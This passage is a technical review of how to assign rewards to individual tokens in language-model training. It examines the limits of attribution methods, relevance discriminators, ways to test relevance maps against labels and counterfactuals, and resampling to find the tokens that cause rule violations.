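Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general limit on using an input's attribution alone to predict how the model would respond if that input changed somewhat, for instance whether the output would rise or fall.

The theorem covers attributions that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values. Linear here means that if the model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes in question, and that the model could be any member of a class flexible enough to include simple piecewise linear functions. Neural networks are easily flexible enough.

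Under these conditions, any test based on the attribution satisfies:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the worst-case probability of detecting a behaviour in models that have it, and specificity is the worst-case probability of ruling it out in models that don't. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit, so in the worst case the attribution is no more useful than a random guess.

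The proof relies on the freedom to change a model far from the input. With a single input, completeness forces the score to equal f(x) − f(b), whatever the function does elsewhere. The three functions below all equal 0 at the baseline b = 0 and 1 at x = 2, so each gets a score of 1.

| Function | Attribution at x = 2 | Effect of a small increase in x |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily, f(x) = x/2 | 1 | Output rises |
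| Rises to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat | 1 | None |
| Rises to 1.5 at x = 1, then falls steadily | 1 | Output falls |

Linearity extends the argument to many inputs, because a model can add one of these functions to separate functions of the other inputs without changing the score. Increasing an input with a positive attribution therefore may not raise the output, and an input with a score of zero may still affect it.

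For a reward model, the equivalent question is whether "pedal" would have received a higher reward than "ride". SCAR compares texts that contain "ride" with texts that have a blank in its place. A negative SCAR score means that the reward was lower on average with "ride" than with a blank, but it might be even lower with "pedal".

Bilodeau and colleagues also give evidence that attribution fails outside the worst case. In a simple family of curves, any complete and linear attribution has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of the functions on average. They also trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, but none of text. Integrated gradients and SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler local methods, including the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did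 well on the images.

Consistent with the theorem, all these methods work for linear models, and the plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, developers can run the model repeatedly with different inputs and compare the outputs. This can take many runs. In one example, testing whether a model responds to small changes in ten features takes about 20,000 runs to detect over 90% of the cases with no false alarms. Replacing "ride" with a few likely alternatives would take far fewer runs, because the question is much narrower.

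The two kinds of shortcut fail in different ways. P2T's gradient estimate is exposed to saturation, though the theorem does not apply to it because it does not satisfy completeness. Integrated gradients and Shapley values avoid the simplest cases of saturation by comparing the input with a baseline, but this brings them within the theorem.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, because equally good models can depend on the same features to different degrees. The words of a phrase are often strongly correlated, so their ranking could differ between two equally accurate reward models.

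### Which faults a trained discriminator shares

A relevance discriminator avoids most of these problems because its scores are direct outputs rather than attributions, so they need no gradient, baseline or path. Two networks that compute the same function therefore give the same scores. A flat output curve means only that the discriminator is confident. The impossibility theorem does not apply because nobody uses the scores to infer how another model would respond to a change.

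For the same reason, the scores are not evidence of what the judge or the policy depends on. If a judge fails Lila's story because of the word "bike", a discriminator that correctly marks "ride" will hide the judge's mistake.

The discriminator's scores also depend on a convention, though a more visible one than a null token. If *Rubrics to Tokens* had asked its annotator for only the offending word instead of a complete sentence or phrase, the discriminator would have learned to score the same story differently. But a developer can read the instructions and compare the scores with new labels. The scores can still be manipulated, because a discriminator is a neural network, and small changes in wording could change its scores without changing the verdict.

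*Rubrics to Tokens* can introduce noise when it turns the scores into advantages. For a global constraint such as a cheerful tone, standardising within the response cancels the scores out only if they are exactly equal. Suppose the response meets the constraint, and the discriminator arbitrarily gives half the tokens a relevance of 0.97 and the other half 0.99. The mean is 0.98 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the tokens get advantages of −1 and +1 for that constraint. Unless the implementation guards against very small standard deviations, this difference of 0.02 becomes a substantial training signal. Leaving global constraints out of the token-level term would avoid this, since the response-level advantage already covers them.

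## How can a relevance map be tested?

A discriminator's map and an attribution of a reward model's score can look identical, but they need different tests. The discriminator scores the text, so developers can compare its scores with labels. An attribution describes what a model's output depends on, which nobody can learn from reading the response, so researchers test it by changing the model or its input and comparing the effects with the map. All of these tests have known flaws, so a good result on one rarely settles whether the map is faithful.

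### Maps that look right

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that an attribution map's appearance proves little about whether it reflects the model. They compared maps for image classifiers with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines. The edge detector uses neither the classifier nor its training data, but its outlines looked strikingly like some of the maps and fell on the parts of the image that seemed relevant to the classifier's answer.

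The equivalent for text is a program that colours every occurrence of the banned word. Its map of Lila's story would look perfect, but it would be the same for every judge, even one that ignores "ride" and fails the story because of "bike". Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, argue that datasets for testing faithfulness should have no human labels of the right tokens, because such labels would favour methods that match human intuition over methods that describe the model.

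### Randomising the model's weights

In their main test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained model's weights with random numbers, either all at once or layer by layer from the output down. The model loses what it learned, so its attribution map should change. Plain gradients passed this test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed because its map stayed nearly the same however many layers the researchers randomised.

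Gradient times input and integrated gradients had mixed results. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after the weights in several blocks of layers were randomized. The signed scores had almost no correlation with the original ones, but their absolute values still resembled the original absolute values. Adebayo and colleagues found that the input can dominate the product of input and gradient, since a dark pixel gets a score near zero whatever the gradient is.

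P2T multiplies a gradient by the difference between a token's embedding and the null token's, then discards the sign. A token whose embedding is far from the null token's could therefore get a large weight under almost any reward model. Developers could check this by running P2T on a reward model with random weights and comparing the resulting map with the trained model's.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, agree that a map should depend on the model's weights but dispute that this test can rank methods. Two maps of pure noise are uncorrelated, so a method that outputs noise gets an excellent score. Randomising only the later layers also leaves much of the model intact. If the early layers ignore part of the input, the later ones cannot use it, and a faithful map should give that part near-zero relevance both before and after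 randomisation. In networks with skip connections, such as transformers, even the outputs can stay similar when one layer is randomised.

Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP failed the randomisation test because their maps changed too little, but they did much better than gradients on another test, predicting the effect of blurring parts of an image. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when the images contained two objects and only one determined the label.

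*Unifying VXAI* (2025) describes a more recent version of the test, which averages the results over slightly noisy copies of each input to make them more stable. Sarpong and Commey consider passing the test necessary but not sufficient, because a map can depend on the weights and still be useless for the task. A discriminator passes automatically because its scores are its output.

### Deleting and inserting tokens

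A more direct test is to change the text. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses a deletion test, which replaces the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens with zeros and measures how far the probability of the correct next token falls. It also uses an insertion test, which keeps only the top-ranked tokens and checks whether the probability still falls. If the map is faithful, the drop should be large in the deletion test and small in the insertion test.

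Suppose a judge gives Lila's story a 0.9 probability of breaking the ban. If the judge relies on "ride", removing that word might lower the probability to 0.1. If it relies on "bike", the probability would stay near 0.9, which would show that the map highlighting "ride" is wrong. The test also works when the story contains "ride" twice, because it removes tokens cumulatively. If a map ranks both occurrences at the top, the probability drops once both are removed, even though each has a leave-one-out score of zero.

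The main objection is that text with words removed is unlike the model's training data, so a change in the output may show how the model reacts to damaged text rather than how much it relied on the missing words. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured how often altered text is abnormal for two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model. They counted a text as abnormal if the model assigned it a lower probability than it assigned to 99% of the original sentences. The ranges cover three attribution methods for choosing which tokens to change and, in the last row, three editor models.

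| Change to the chosen tokens | Abnormal for the instruction-tuned model | Abnormal for the model fine-tuned on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 20–81% | 0.3–2.3% |
| Replace them with a mask token | 93–99% | 0–0.5% |
| Replace them with an "unknown" token | 97–100% | 0.6–1.8% |
| Have another model rewrite them | 1–11% | 0.4–2.0% |

The ranking of attribution methods also changed depending on what replaced the tokens, but stayed consistent when an editor model rewrote them. Reward models are also fine-tuned, so the problem may be smaller for them than for general-purpose models. But a low rate of abnormal text does not guarantee sensible scores, so developers would have to measure both.

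In Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's own test, they mask the 10% of tokens that an attribution method ranks highest, and an editor model fills the gaps with fluent text meant to change the classifier's answer. If the answer stays the same, they mask another 10%, up to a limit of 50%. With a better attribution method, they should need to mask fewer tokens to change the answer. The table shows the average share of tokens they had to mask in short film reviews, using the fine-tuned model.

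| Attribution method | Tokens masked |
|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 32–36% |
| Leave-one-out | 33–37% |
| Gradient times input | 41–42% |
| Integrated gradients | 44–46% |
| KernelSHAP, a form of SHAP | 44–46% |
| Random order | 44–46% |

Integrated gradients did no better than chance, but the test used only five steps between the baseline and the input, far fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. On news articles, no method beat a random order by much. The result also depends on the editor, since a skilful one may change the answer even when the attribution picks poor tokens.

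The size of the gradient did better than gradient times input here, but it gave worse results on HealthBench in Grad2Reward's experiments. These results don't contradict each other, because the models and tasks differ, but a ranking from a faithfulness test may not carry over to training.

### The same output by another route

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) draws the strong conclusion from tests of this kind that its method better captures the model's causal reasoning. The method traces influence through the text that the model has already generated, and it beat a simpler version in all 40 comparisons on two sets of questions, by 11% on average.

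Zhang and McMillan (2025) argue in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* that a network can reach the same output through different internal computations, and that tests based only on the output cannot distinguish these computations. To demonstrate this, they optimised maps directly for the insertion test on image classifiers. On ResNet50, these maps scored 0.85, compared with 0.57 for the best established method.

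They then identified the internal features that supported the classifier's original answer and switched them off, starting with the most influential, until the probability of that answer fell by half. They repeated the insertion test with those features off. A map that relies on the original computation should then score much lower. The established methods kept 36–46% of their scores, while the optimised maps kept 79% on one network and 82% on another. Switching off the same number of random features hardly changed the scores.

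The optimisation even made the classifiers detect objects in a completely black image for 93–100% of the target classes. Adding the deletion test would have given some warning, because the optimised maps did worse on it than maps from nearly every other method.

These maps were built to exploit the test, so they show that a high insertion score can mislead, but not that ordinary attributions usually do. All the experiments used images, and a related check on a vision transformer did not distinguish the optimised maps from AttnLRP's. How a model computes its output may matter less for token rewards than for explaining the model. If replacing "ride" with "pedal" reliably raises the reward, a developer can use that without knowing how the reward model computed it. But if the test uses blanked-out text and the reward model handles ordinary text differently, the result may not apply to ordinary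 text.

### Planting a violation

Researchers can avoid guessing what a model relies on by training it to rely on something they chose. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) does this with text classifiers by inserting invented tokens into some training examples and letting those tokens determine the label. In the simplest version, one token means "positive" and another "negative". In a harder version, both appear and the label depends on which comes first.

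Two checks confirmed that the classifiers had learned the shortcut. On new texts containing it, they were right at least 99.7% of the time, while classifiers trained without it did no better than chance (50%). So the invented tokens must have determined the answer. The researchers then measured how many of these tokens an attribution method ranked at the top, and how far down the ranking they had to go to find all of them.

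Some of the most popular settings did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had dismissed as too simple worked very well for BERT. Small choices, such as which baseline to use or whether to attribute the probability or the underlying score, could change the result considerably.

The ban on "ride" suits this test well, but ordinary stories would not be enough. "Ride" usually appears near "bike" or "horse", so a reward model could learn to fail stories about bicycles and still be right most of the time. Developers would have to insert "ride" at random into texts on every subject and include many bicycle stories without it. The reward model could then succeed only by detecting the word itself, so developers would know that the map should highlight "ride".

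A planted rule is unusually clear-cut, so a method that finds an invented token with a perfectly reliable effect may still miss the many weak cues that make a story sound gloomy. Bastings and colleagues also limited their tests to rules about particular words and their order, because a map of coloured tokens shows more abstract rules poorly.

### Real failures of language models

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tested attribution on naturally occurring mistakes rather than planted ones. They collected failures of small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks, including IFEval. Four language models proposed the token where each response first went wrong, and people checked the proposals. The researchers then looked for an alternative token that would have corrected the response. They used AttnLRP to attribute the model's preference for the wrong token to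 the preceding text.

Only 17% to 41% of the failures were usable, depending on the benchmark. On IFEval, the researchers excluded two thirds of the failures because they could not find a suitable alternative. The results therefore describe failures with a clear turning point, not gradual ones such as a story that slowly exceeds its word limit.

In 23 of 57 cases from three of the benchmarks, the relevance map of the input did not help explain the mistake. Tracing relevance through the model's layers explained some of these cases, but many mathematical errors remained unexplained. In one, the model wrote the digit 0 instead of 1 while calculating a power, and no word in the prompt could explain the error.

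Deciding whether a map explains a failure is itself a judgement of plausibility. Before discussing their criteria, two annotators agreed on 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Afterwards they agreed on 88% of a set of coding failures.

Tan and colleagues also ran a deletion test on 60 failures. They masked the top-ranked tokens until the model no longer preferred the wrong one.

| Method | Average tokens masked | Failures changed |
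|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

This is good evidence that relevance propagation finds influential tokens faster than plain gradients. It does not show that the model then chose a correct token. The comparison also did not include masking tokens in random order, which would have shown how easily any masking changes the answer.

Tan and colleagues suggest using such scores as a training signal. Their experiments explain why a policy chose a token, not why a reward model gave a response its score, so they support this suggestion only indirectly. In one failure, the prompt banned commas, but the model wrote one after "golden halls". The relevance maps highlighted "not allowed" and "commas" in the prompt. This helps explain the mistake, but training assigns rewards to response tokens.

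### Disagreement between methods

For the same comma, the plain gradient highlighted "Japan" and "Shakespearean", words about the topic and style of the requested text. Bastings and colleagues give a clearer example from a film review, where the word "eastwood" got the highest score from the size of the gradient, the lowest from both gradient times input and LIME, and a middling one from integrated gradients.

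Different methods measure different effects, so such disagreement does not prove that a method has failed at its own task. But because the methods disagree, a developer who chooses one also chooses which tokens to reward. Agreement is also weak evidence, since methods such as AttnLRP and CP-LRP share most of their rules and may share mistakes.

Developers cannot simply adopt the method that won someone else's comparison. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on eight image models and found that the rankings changed with the type of network. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) found that on pictures of large, centred objects, a fixed blob in the middle located the object better than most real methods. Both studies concern images, but on text, a map that always highlighted the last sentence could similarly do well if most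 violations occurred there.

### Testing only familiar changes

In August 2026 a team at Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models, proposed a stricter standard. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call an attribution faithful only if it meets two conditions for a stated set of changes to the model or its input. Under agreement, the scores must predict the effect of each change to within a chosen tolerance:

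|actual change in output − predicted change| ≤ tolerance

Validity requires that the model's training included the kind of changes used in the test. Madsen and colleagues argue that gradients don't meet the agreement condition when the changes are large, and that replacing tokens with an arbitrary placeholder doesn't meet the validity condition.

They propose training the model on text with tokens masked at random, so that it learns what a missing token means. Their own model, Steerling-8B, works this way. The standard favours the company's approach, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the product. That reasoning casts doubt on any leave-one-out score that uses a padding token the reward model has rarely seen inside a response.

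Developers who train with masks must also decide what score a masked response should get. Suppose a reward model estimates the probability that a story obeys the ban, and that the word after "Lila didn't just" is "ride" in 80% of similar training stories. Lila's story scores 0. If developers hide the word but keep the story's original verdict as the training target, the model learns to give the masked version about 0.2, because the hidden word is probably "ride". The leave-one-out score is then −0.2. If they rerun the rule check on the masked text, the story passes, the model learns to give it 1, and the score is −1. Both models have trained on masked text, but the first score measures how much revealing the word changes the model's prediction about the original story, while the second measures how much hiding the word from the rule check changes the verdict.

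Replacing "ride" with "pedal" avoids this problem, since the result is an ordinary story of the kind that reward models already see in training.

### What a map should pass before it assigns rewards

The most useful test of a reward model's attribution is whether it predicts how the reward changes when tokens are replaced with realistic alternatives. Developers could take 200 of the policy's responses, choose ten tokens with high attribution scores and ten with low scores in each, and replace them one at a time with other words the policy might have written. That takes about 4,000 runs of the reward model, which is practical because the test is needed only occasionally. Replacing the high-scoring tokens should change the reward much more than replacing the low-scoring ones, and if the method gives signed scores, they should also predict the direction of the change. For P2T, developers should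 repeat the test with the padding token as the replacement to see how well the gradient approximates the effect it is supposed to estimate.

The method should also find planted violations, including repeated ones, and give a clearly different map when the reward model has random weights. If switching to another reasonable null token moves most of the credit to different words, the map depends too much on an arbitrary choice to be used for deciding which words to penalise.

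A discriminator needs other tests. Developers could keep Lila's story the same and ban "park" instead of "ride". The high scores should move from the last sentence to the place where Lila takes her bike to the park. If they don't move, the discriminator is marking words that often break rules without using its constraint. Developers could also keep the original ban and change "ride" to "pedal" in the story. The relevance at that position should fall close to zero, and the rule check independently confirms that the violation is gone.

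Developers would have to repeat these tests on new responses during training, because the policy's writing changes as it learns, and a map that was accurate for early responses may be wrong for later ones.

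## Does the highlighted text match the violation?

A relevance discriminator is supposed to find the text that violates a constraint, regardless of why the policy wrote it. Anyone who reads Lila's story can check whether the map highlights "ride". A response can violate other constraints without containing any particular offending text, so developers have to decide what a correct map would look like before they can measure accuracy.

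### Four published maps

*Rubrics to Tokens* includes maps for four constraints, each with one response that meets the constraint and one that breaks it. For the ban on "ride", the compliant response describes a rainy morning and scores near zero throughout. Lila's story, which breaks the ban, scores high on "ride" and the tokens around it.

Another constraint requires the response to state that human greenhouse gas emissions are the main cause of recent global warming. One response does so, and the other attributes the warming to changes in solar activity. The discriminator gives high scores to the correct statement in the first and to the false one in the second. A keyword search would not separate the two responses, since both mention warming and human actions, so the discriminator seems to have learned something about meaning.

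The other two maps are less helpful. One constraint requires the response to start with "My Answer:". When a response starts with "Answer:" instead, the scores collapse across the whole response, although a person would probably point to the first word. The last constraint requires capital letters throughout. Only nine of the violating response's 48 words are in lower case, yet every token gets a high score, as does every token of the compliant response.

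Both results follow from the labelling scheme, in which the annotator marks no text for a missing element and all of it for a global constraint. The discriminator has therefore learned its labels correctly, but those labels do not show where the violation is.

The warming map doesn't follow the written scheme. The second response lacks the required statement, so the annotator should have marked nothing there. Perhaps the annotator marked false statements anyway when they were on the right subject, or perhaps the discriminator generalised from constraints that forbid certain claims. Either way, the map is more useful than the scheme would suggest, but developers can't rely on the scheme to predict what the discriminator will mark.

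### Which violations have a location

The table combines three of the published constraints (the ban on "ride", the capital letters and the warming claim) with invented ones.

| Type of constraint | Example | Where is the violation? |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden element | Do not use "ride" | At each occurrence of the word |
| Required element, anywhere | Mention a bicycle | Nowhere |
| Required element, fixed place | End with a question | At the end, where the question should be |
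| Count or length | Stay under 100 words | Nowhere in particular, since many different cuts would fix it |
| Format of every word | Use only capital letters | At each lower-case word |
| Style | Keep a cheerful tone | Sometimes in a few gloomy sentences, sometimes spread throughout |
| Factual claim | Say that human emissions cause warming | At the false statement, or nowhere if the response avoids the subject |
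| Relation between distant parts | Keep Lila's age consistent | In two places, either of which could be wrong |

Suppose Lila is six in the first sentence of a story and nine in the last. Changing either number would fix the story. If the discriminator processes text only from left to right, it scores "six" before it reaches "nine", so it can mark only "nine" as a contradiction. Marking the later number is a reasonable convention, but nothing in the story shows that the later number is the wrong one.

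The wording of some constraints may determine whether the discriminator looks for a location. "Use only capital letters" sounds like a rule about the whole response, and the scheme treats it as one. "Do not use lower-case letters" means the same but sounds like a ban on particular elements, so an annotator following the scheme could mark just the nine offending words. Developers could reword some constraints this way before labelling them, but that wouldn't help with an omission such as the missing bicycle, which has no location in the response.

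### Measuring the overlap

Researchers usually measure how well a detector finds text with precision and recall. Precision is the share of the marked tokens that belong to the violation, and recall is the share of the violation's tokens that the detector marks. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Measured by word rather than by token, the capital-letters map has 100% recall because it marks all nine lower-case words. Its precision is only 19% because it also marks 39 correct words, and its F1 is 0.32.

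Accuracy, the share of tokens that a detector classifies correctly, can be very misleading here. *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025) trained detectors to mark hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported text. The detectors classified 95% to 96% of tokens correctly, but the best F1 was 0.35. Only 4% of the tokens were part of a hallucination, so a detector that marked nothing would have been about 96% accurate.

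*Rubrics to Tokens* reports no token-level precision, recall or F1 for its discriminator. The direct evidence that the discriminator finds violations is the four pairs of maps, presented as case studies. The paper's benchmark scores measure the trained policy, which could improve even if many of the maps were wrong.

### Comparing CoCA's scores with annotated words

Zhu and colleagues checked CoCA's relevance scores, which measure how much a criterion changes the policy's predictions. They sampled 500 criterion-response pairs in medicine and 500 in science. GPT-6 Astra marked the words that expressed content relevant to the criterion, along with supporting words such as headings and transitions. The researchers reviewed 20% of these annotations by hand, then compared the average divergence in predictions on the marked words with the average on the rest.

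| Average divergence on marked words | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than on the other words | 97.6% | 100% |
| At least 1.5 times as high | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| At least twice as high | 47.0% | 61.6% |
| At least three times as high | 19.2% | 31.6% |

The scores clearly carry information about relevance, but we can learn little about individual words from a difference between averages. Suppose a response has 100 tokens and the annotator marks ten. One marked token has a divergence of 0.4 and the other nine have zero, so their average is 0.04. Among the 90 unmarked tokens, six have a divergence of 0.3 and the rest have zero, for an average of 0.02. The marked tokens score twice as high on average, yet six of the seven tokens with nonzero divergence are unmarked. Highlighting those seven tokens would give a precision of 14% and a recall of 10%.

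Zhu and colleagues argue that perfect rankings are unnecessary. They prove that CoCA gives irrelevant tokens less credit than an even split would, provided that the relevant tokens have the higher average divergence and:

β < 8 × (difference between the averages) / (range of the divergences)²

In the example, this limit is 8 × 0.02 / 0.4², or 1, while CoCA uses a β of 5 for medicine. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and here CoCA still improves slightly on an even split, giving the unmarked tokens about 87% of the credit instead of 90%. The annotation check supports the assumption about the averages but does not test whether β is below the limit.

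The check also tests relevance in general, without separate results for criteria that the response failed. The comparison needs at least one marked word in each pair, so it cannot cover a response that omits the required content and everything related to it. In the published medical example, the criterion concerns when to seek medical attention. The scores are high on the advice to seek it and on the conditions for doing so, and much lower on general care advice. This shows that CoCA can distinguish a criterion from the wider topic, but not that it can find what is wrong with a bad answer.

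### What trained detectors achieve on other tasks

Detecting hallucinations is a similar task with much better test data. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines human-labelled datasets into a benchmark of 6,461 responses across six tasks, including summarisation, question answering and translation. The table shows F1 scores for four detectors, both averaged over the six tasks and on three sets of summaries. The RAGTruth detector and LettuceDetect were trained on RAGTruth data, PsiloQA was trained on synthetic examples, and GPT-5-mini was given only instructions.

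| Detector | Six-task average | RAGTruth summaries | FaithBench summaries | Summaries by older systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.518 | 0.835 | 0.323 | 0.357 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.482 | 0.695 | 0.307 | 0.559 |
| PsiloQA | 0.239 | 0.053 | 0.225 | 0.547 |
| GPT-5-mini, with reasoning | 0.498 | 0.541 | 0.387 | 0.514 |

Trained detectors can work very well on familiar data. The RAGTruth detector's best score was 0.865, on questions from its own collection. But its score fell by more than half on summaries from other collections, even though the task was the same. A relevance discriminator could have the same problem with a new kind of constraint or with text written by a different policy.

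Huang and Lane trace part of the problem to how common errors were in the training data. In PsiloQA, 96% of the training examples contained a hallucination, and the detector trained on them marked far too much text when errors were rare. The RAGTruth detector was trained on summaries with few errors and marked too little text elsewhere. This matters for *Rubrics to Tokens*, which deliberately created violations for its training set. As the policy improves, violations become rarer, and the discriminator may more often mark words that aren't part of a violation. The separate verdict still prevents a false mark in a compliant response from becoming a penalty.

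Qwen3-4B also marked hallucinations better when it reasoned first, scoring 0.442 compared with 0.298 when it marked them immediately. A relevance discriminator can't reason first because it scores each token directly. Its advantage is that it was trained on the task, while Qwen3-4B only had instructions.

Hallucinations are usually harder to find than banned words, because a detector has to compare the response with a source or with known facts. These scores probably understate how well a detector would locate violations of the ban on "ride", but they are a good reason for caution about constraints such as the warming claim.

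### How far people agree

Low scores are partly due to the labels. Suppose a detector marks "didn't just ride a bike" in Lila's story. If the annotator marked only "ride", the detector's precision is 20% and its F1 is 0.33, whereas its F1 is 1 if the annotator marked the whole phrase. *Enoki* (2026) reports that people often mark a phrase containing a hallucination instead of the smallest part that is wrong, so a more precise detector can get a lower score.

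GPT-5-mini's results on the hallucination benchmark show how much boundaries matter. Its marks overlapped with 74.9% of the 10,066 human-marked passages. Its passages were on average 23 words longer than the human ones when it marked too much, and 31 words shorter when it marked too little. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 classify the 2,524 passages that GPT-5-mini missed completely, and it attributed 64% of them to mistakes by the human annotators. That figure is a rough estimate because a language model did the classification.

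Translation researchers have measured human agreement by having several people mark errors in the same text. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) used data from the 2023 and 2025 WMT translation competitions to compare how well people agree with each other and how well they agree with four language models. *LQM* (2026) measured agreement between people on 377 other items. The table's figures are all F1 scores, and the rows for language models show the best model on each measure.

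| Comparison | Passages that overlap at all | Characters in common | Identical passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, WMT 2023 | 0.51 | 0.43 | – |
| People and language models, WMT 2023 | 0.44 | 0.39 | – |
| People, WMT 2025 | 0.45 | 0.43 | – |
| People and language models, WMT 2025 | 0.31 | 0.18 | – |
| People, *LQM* | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.44 |

The *LQM* annotators usually found the same errors but disagreed about where they began and ended. In the competition data, people often disagreed about whether there was an error at all, perhaps because most of the texts were long. They agreed more on major errors than on minor ones, with F1 scores of 0.32 and 0.23 for the 2025 texts. They also had trouble agreeing on where text was missing, with an F1 of only 0.20 for the same texts.

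If two careful people reach an F1 of only 0.5 with each other, a discriminator that reaches 0.5 with one of them may be as accurate as the labels can measure. *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (2025) therefore tests its methods against several people's labels and uses human agreement as the baseline. Developers could do the same for constraints and report each type separately, since people would probably agree almost perfectly about banned words and much less about tone.

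### Learning a language model's view of relevance

*Rubrics to Tokens* got its labels from a language model, so its discriminator learns that model's judgments of relevance. Those labels also depend on the instructions the model was given. For a comparison, the researchers wrote a simpler prompt that asked for the most specific relevant passages even when the whole response seemed related to the constraint. With that prompt, an annotator might have marked only the nine lower-case words in the capital-letters example.

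A discriminator can learn to agree with strong models more closely than most of the models that labelled its training data do. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) had four models mark errors in mathematical solutions, then trained small detectors on a weighted average of their labels. GPT-5 and o3 provided the reference labels for testing. The smallest detector, with 0.6 billion parameters, reached F1 scores of 0.61 to 0.65 on four benchmarks. Three of the four labelling models scored between 0.35 and 0.56, and the best, o4-mini, scored 0.68 to 0.76.

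These scores measure agreement with GPT-5 and o3, which may share mistakes with the models that provided the training labels. Human raters scored the mathematics annotations 4.63 out of 5 on average, which is reassuring, but approving existing annotations is easier than finding every error independently.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) studied this difference with a more subjective task, assigning labels to quotations. GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.47 against people who worked without suggestions. Llama scored 0.44 against the same people but 0.62 against GPT-4, so the two models agreed with each other more than with people. The models also scored significantly higher against labels from people who had reviewed a model's suggestions. The manual review of GPT-6 Astra's annotations for CoCA could have a similar effect.

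Consistent labelling also doesn't show that the labels are correct. In *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026), GPT-5-mini labelled the same reasoning twice, and the labels matched on more than 90% of tokens. But an annotator that always marked "bike" as a violation of the ban on "ride" would be perfectly consistent and wrong. *Learning to Explain* (2026) used a better check, comparing several language models and prompts with human-marked passages before using a model to label data at scale.

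For many constraints, developers could test a discriminator without asking anyone to mark text. A program can find every banned word or lower-case letter and provide exact labels for calculating precision and recall. For constraints that a program can't check, labels can come from the minimal modifications in *Rubrics to Tokens*, because comparing each edited response with its original shows which words GPT-5.2 changed. If a judge confirms that the original passes and the edited version fails, a good discriminator should give the inserted words high scores. When the edit only deletes text, such as the "My" in "My Answer:", there are no inserted words to score.

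## Is the token that shows a violation the one that caused it?

Even a discriminator that locates the violating text perfectly may not show where the policy went wrong. *Rubrics to Tokens* uses a ban on mathematical formulas to illustrate its method, and argues that the penalty should fall only on the tokens that make up the formula. Suppose a user asks how compound interest works, adds this ban, and gets the answer "The equation is as follows: A = P(1 + r)^t." The formula breaks the rule, but the first five words were mostly responsible, because after them the policy was almost certain to write a formula.

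### What each kind of map can establish

The discriminator scores a finished response against one criterion. It has no access to the user's request, the other words the policy might have written, or the policy's internal calculations. An accurate attribution map therefore shows which text bears on the rule, but not how the policy came to write it.

Two policies could produce the same compound-interest answer, word for word, for different reasons. One writes a formula however its sentence begins, while the other writes one only after announcing an equation. The discriminator gives both answers the same relevance map, but the announcement led to the formula only in the second policy's case, so no method that uses the text alone can be right about both.

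Attributing the policy's own output, as Tan and colleagues did for a forbidden comma, adds some of the missing information. For the first token of the formula, an accurate attribution would probably highlight "equation", and perhaps some words in the user's request. But the attribution is computed with the opening words fixed, so it doesn't show whether the policy was likely to write them, or whether a different opening would also have led to a formula.

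AttriCoT, the method in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), goes further back by attributing each part of a piece of reasoning to the parts before it. A developer could use such a method to trace the formula to the announcement, and the announcement to whatever preceded it. But the links describe only the response the policy wrote, not others it might have written.

### Measuring the cause

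Counterfactual resampling measures the effect directly, by comparing how often the policy's continuations break the rule after the written token and after a forced alternative:

effect of a token = violation rate after the written token − violation rate after the alternative

Suppose we sample 50 continuations of each version. A formula appears in 48 of them after "The equation" but in only six after "The idea", so the effect of "equation" is 0.96 − 0.12 = 0.84. At the start of the formula, all 50 continuations break the rule if the policy writes "A". If it writes "Multiply" instead, 45 still include a formula later, so the effect of "A" is only 1.00 − 0.90 = 0.10.

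A second version of the measure compares the violation rate after the written token with the average rate over all the tokens the policy might have written at that point. *CREDO* (Hu, 2026) similarly defines the credit for an agent's action as the expected reward after the action minus the expected reward before it. For violations, the credit is the change in the violation rate. If the policy writes "equation" a quarter of the time and "idea" otherwise, the rate before this word is 0.25 × 0.96 + 0.75 × 0.12, or 0.33. The table covers the whole answer.

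| Text | Violation rate before | Violation rate after | Change | Part of the formula? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.30 | 0.33 | +0.03 | No |
| equation | 0.33 | 0.96 | +0.63 | No |
| is as follows: | 0.96 | 0.97 | +0.01 | No |
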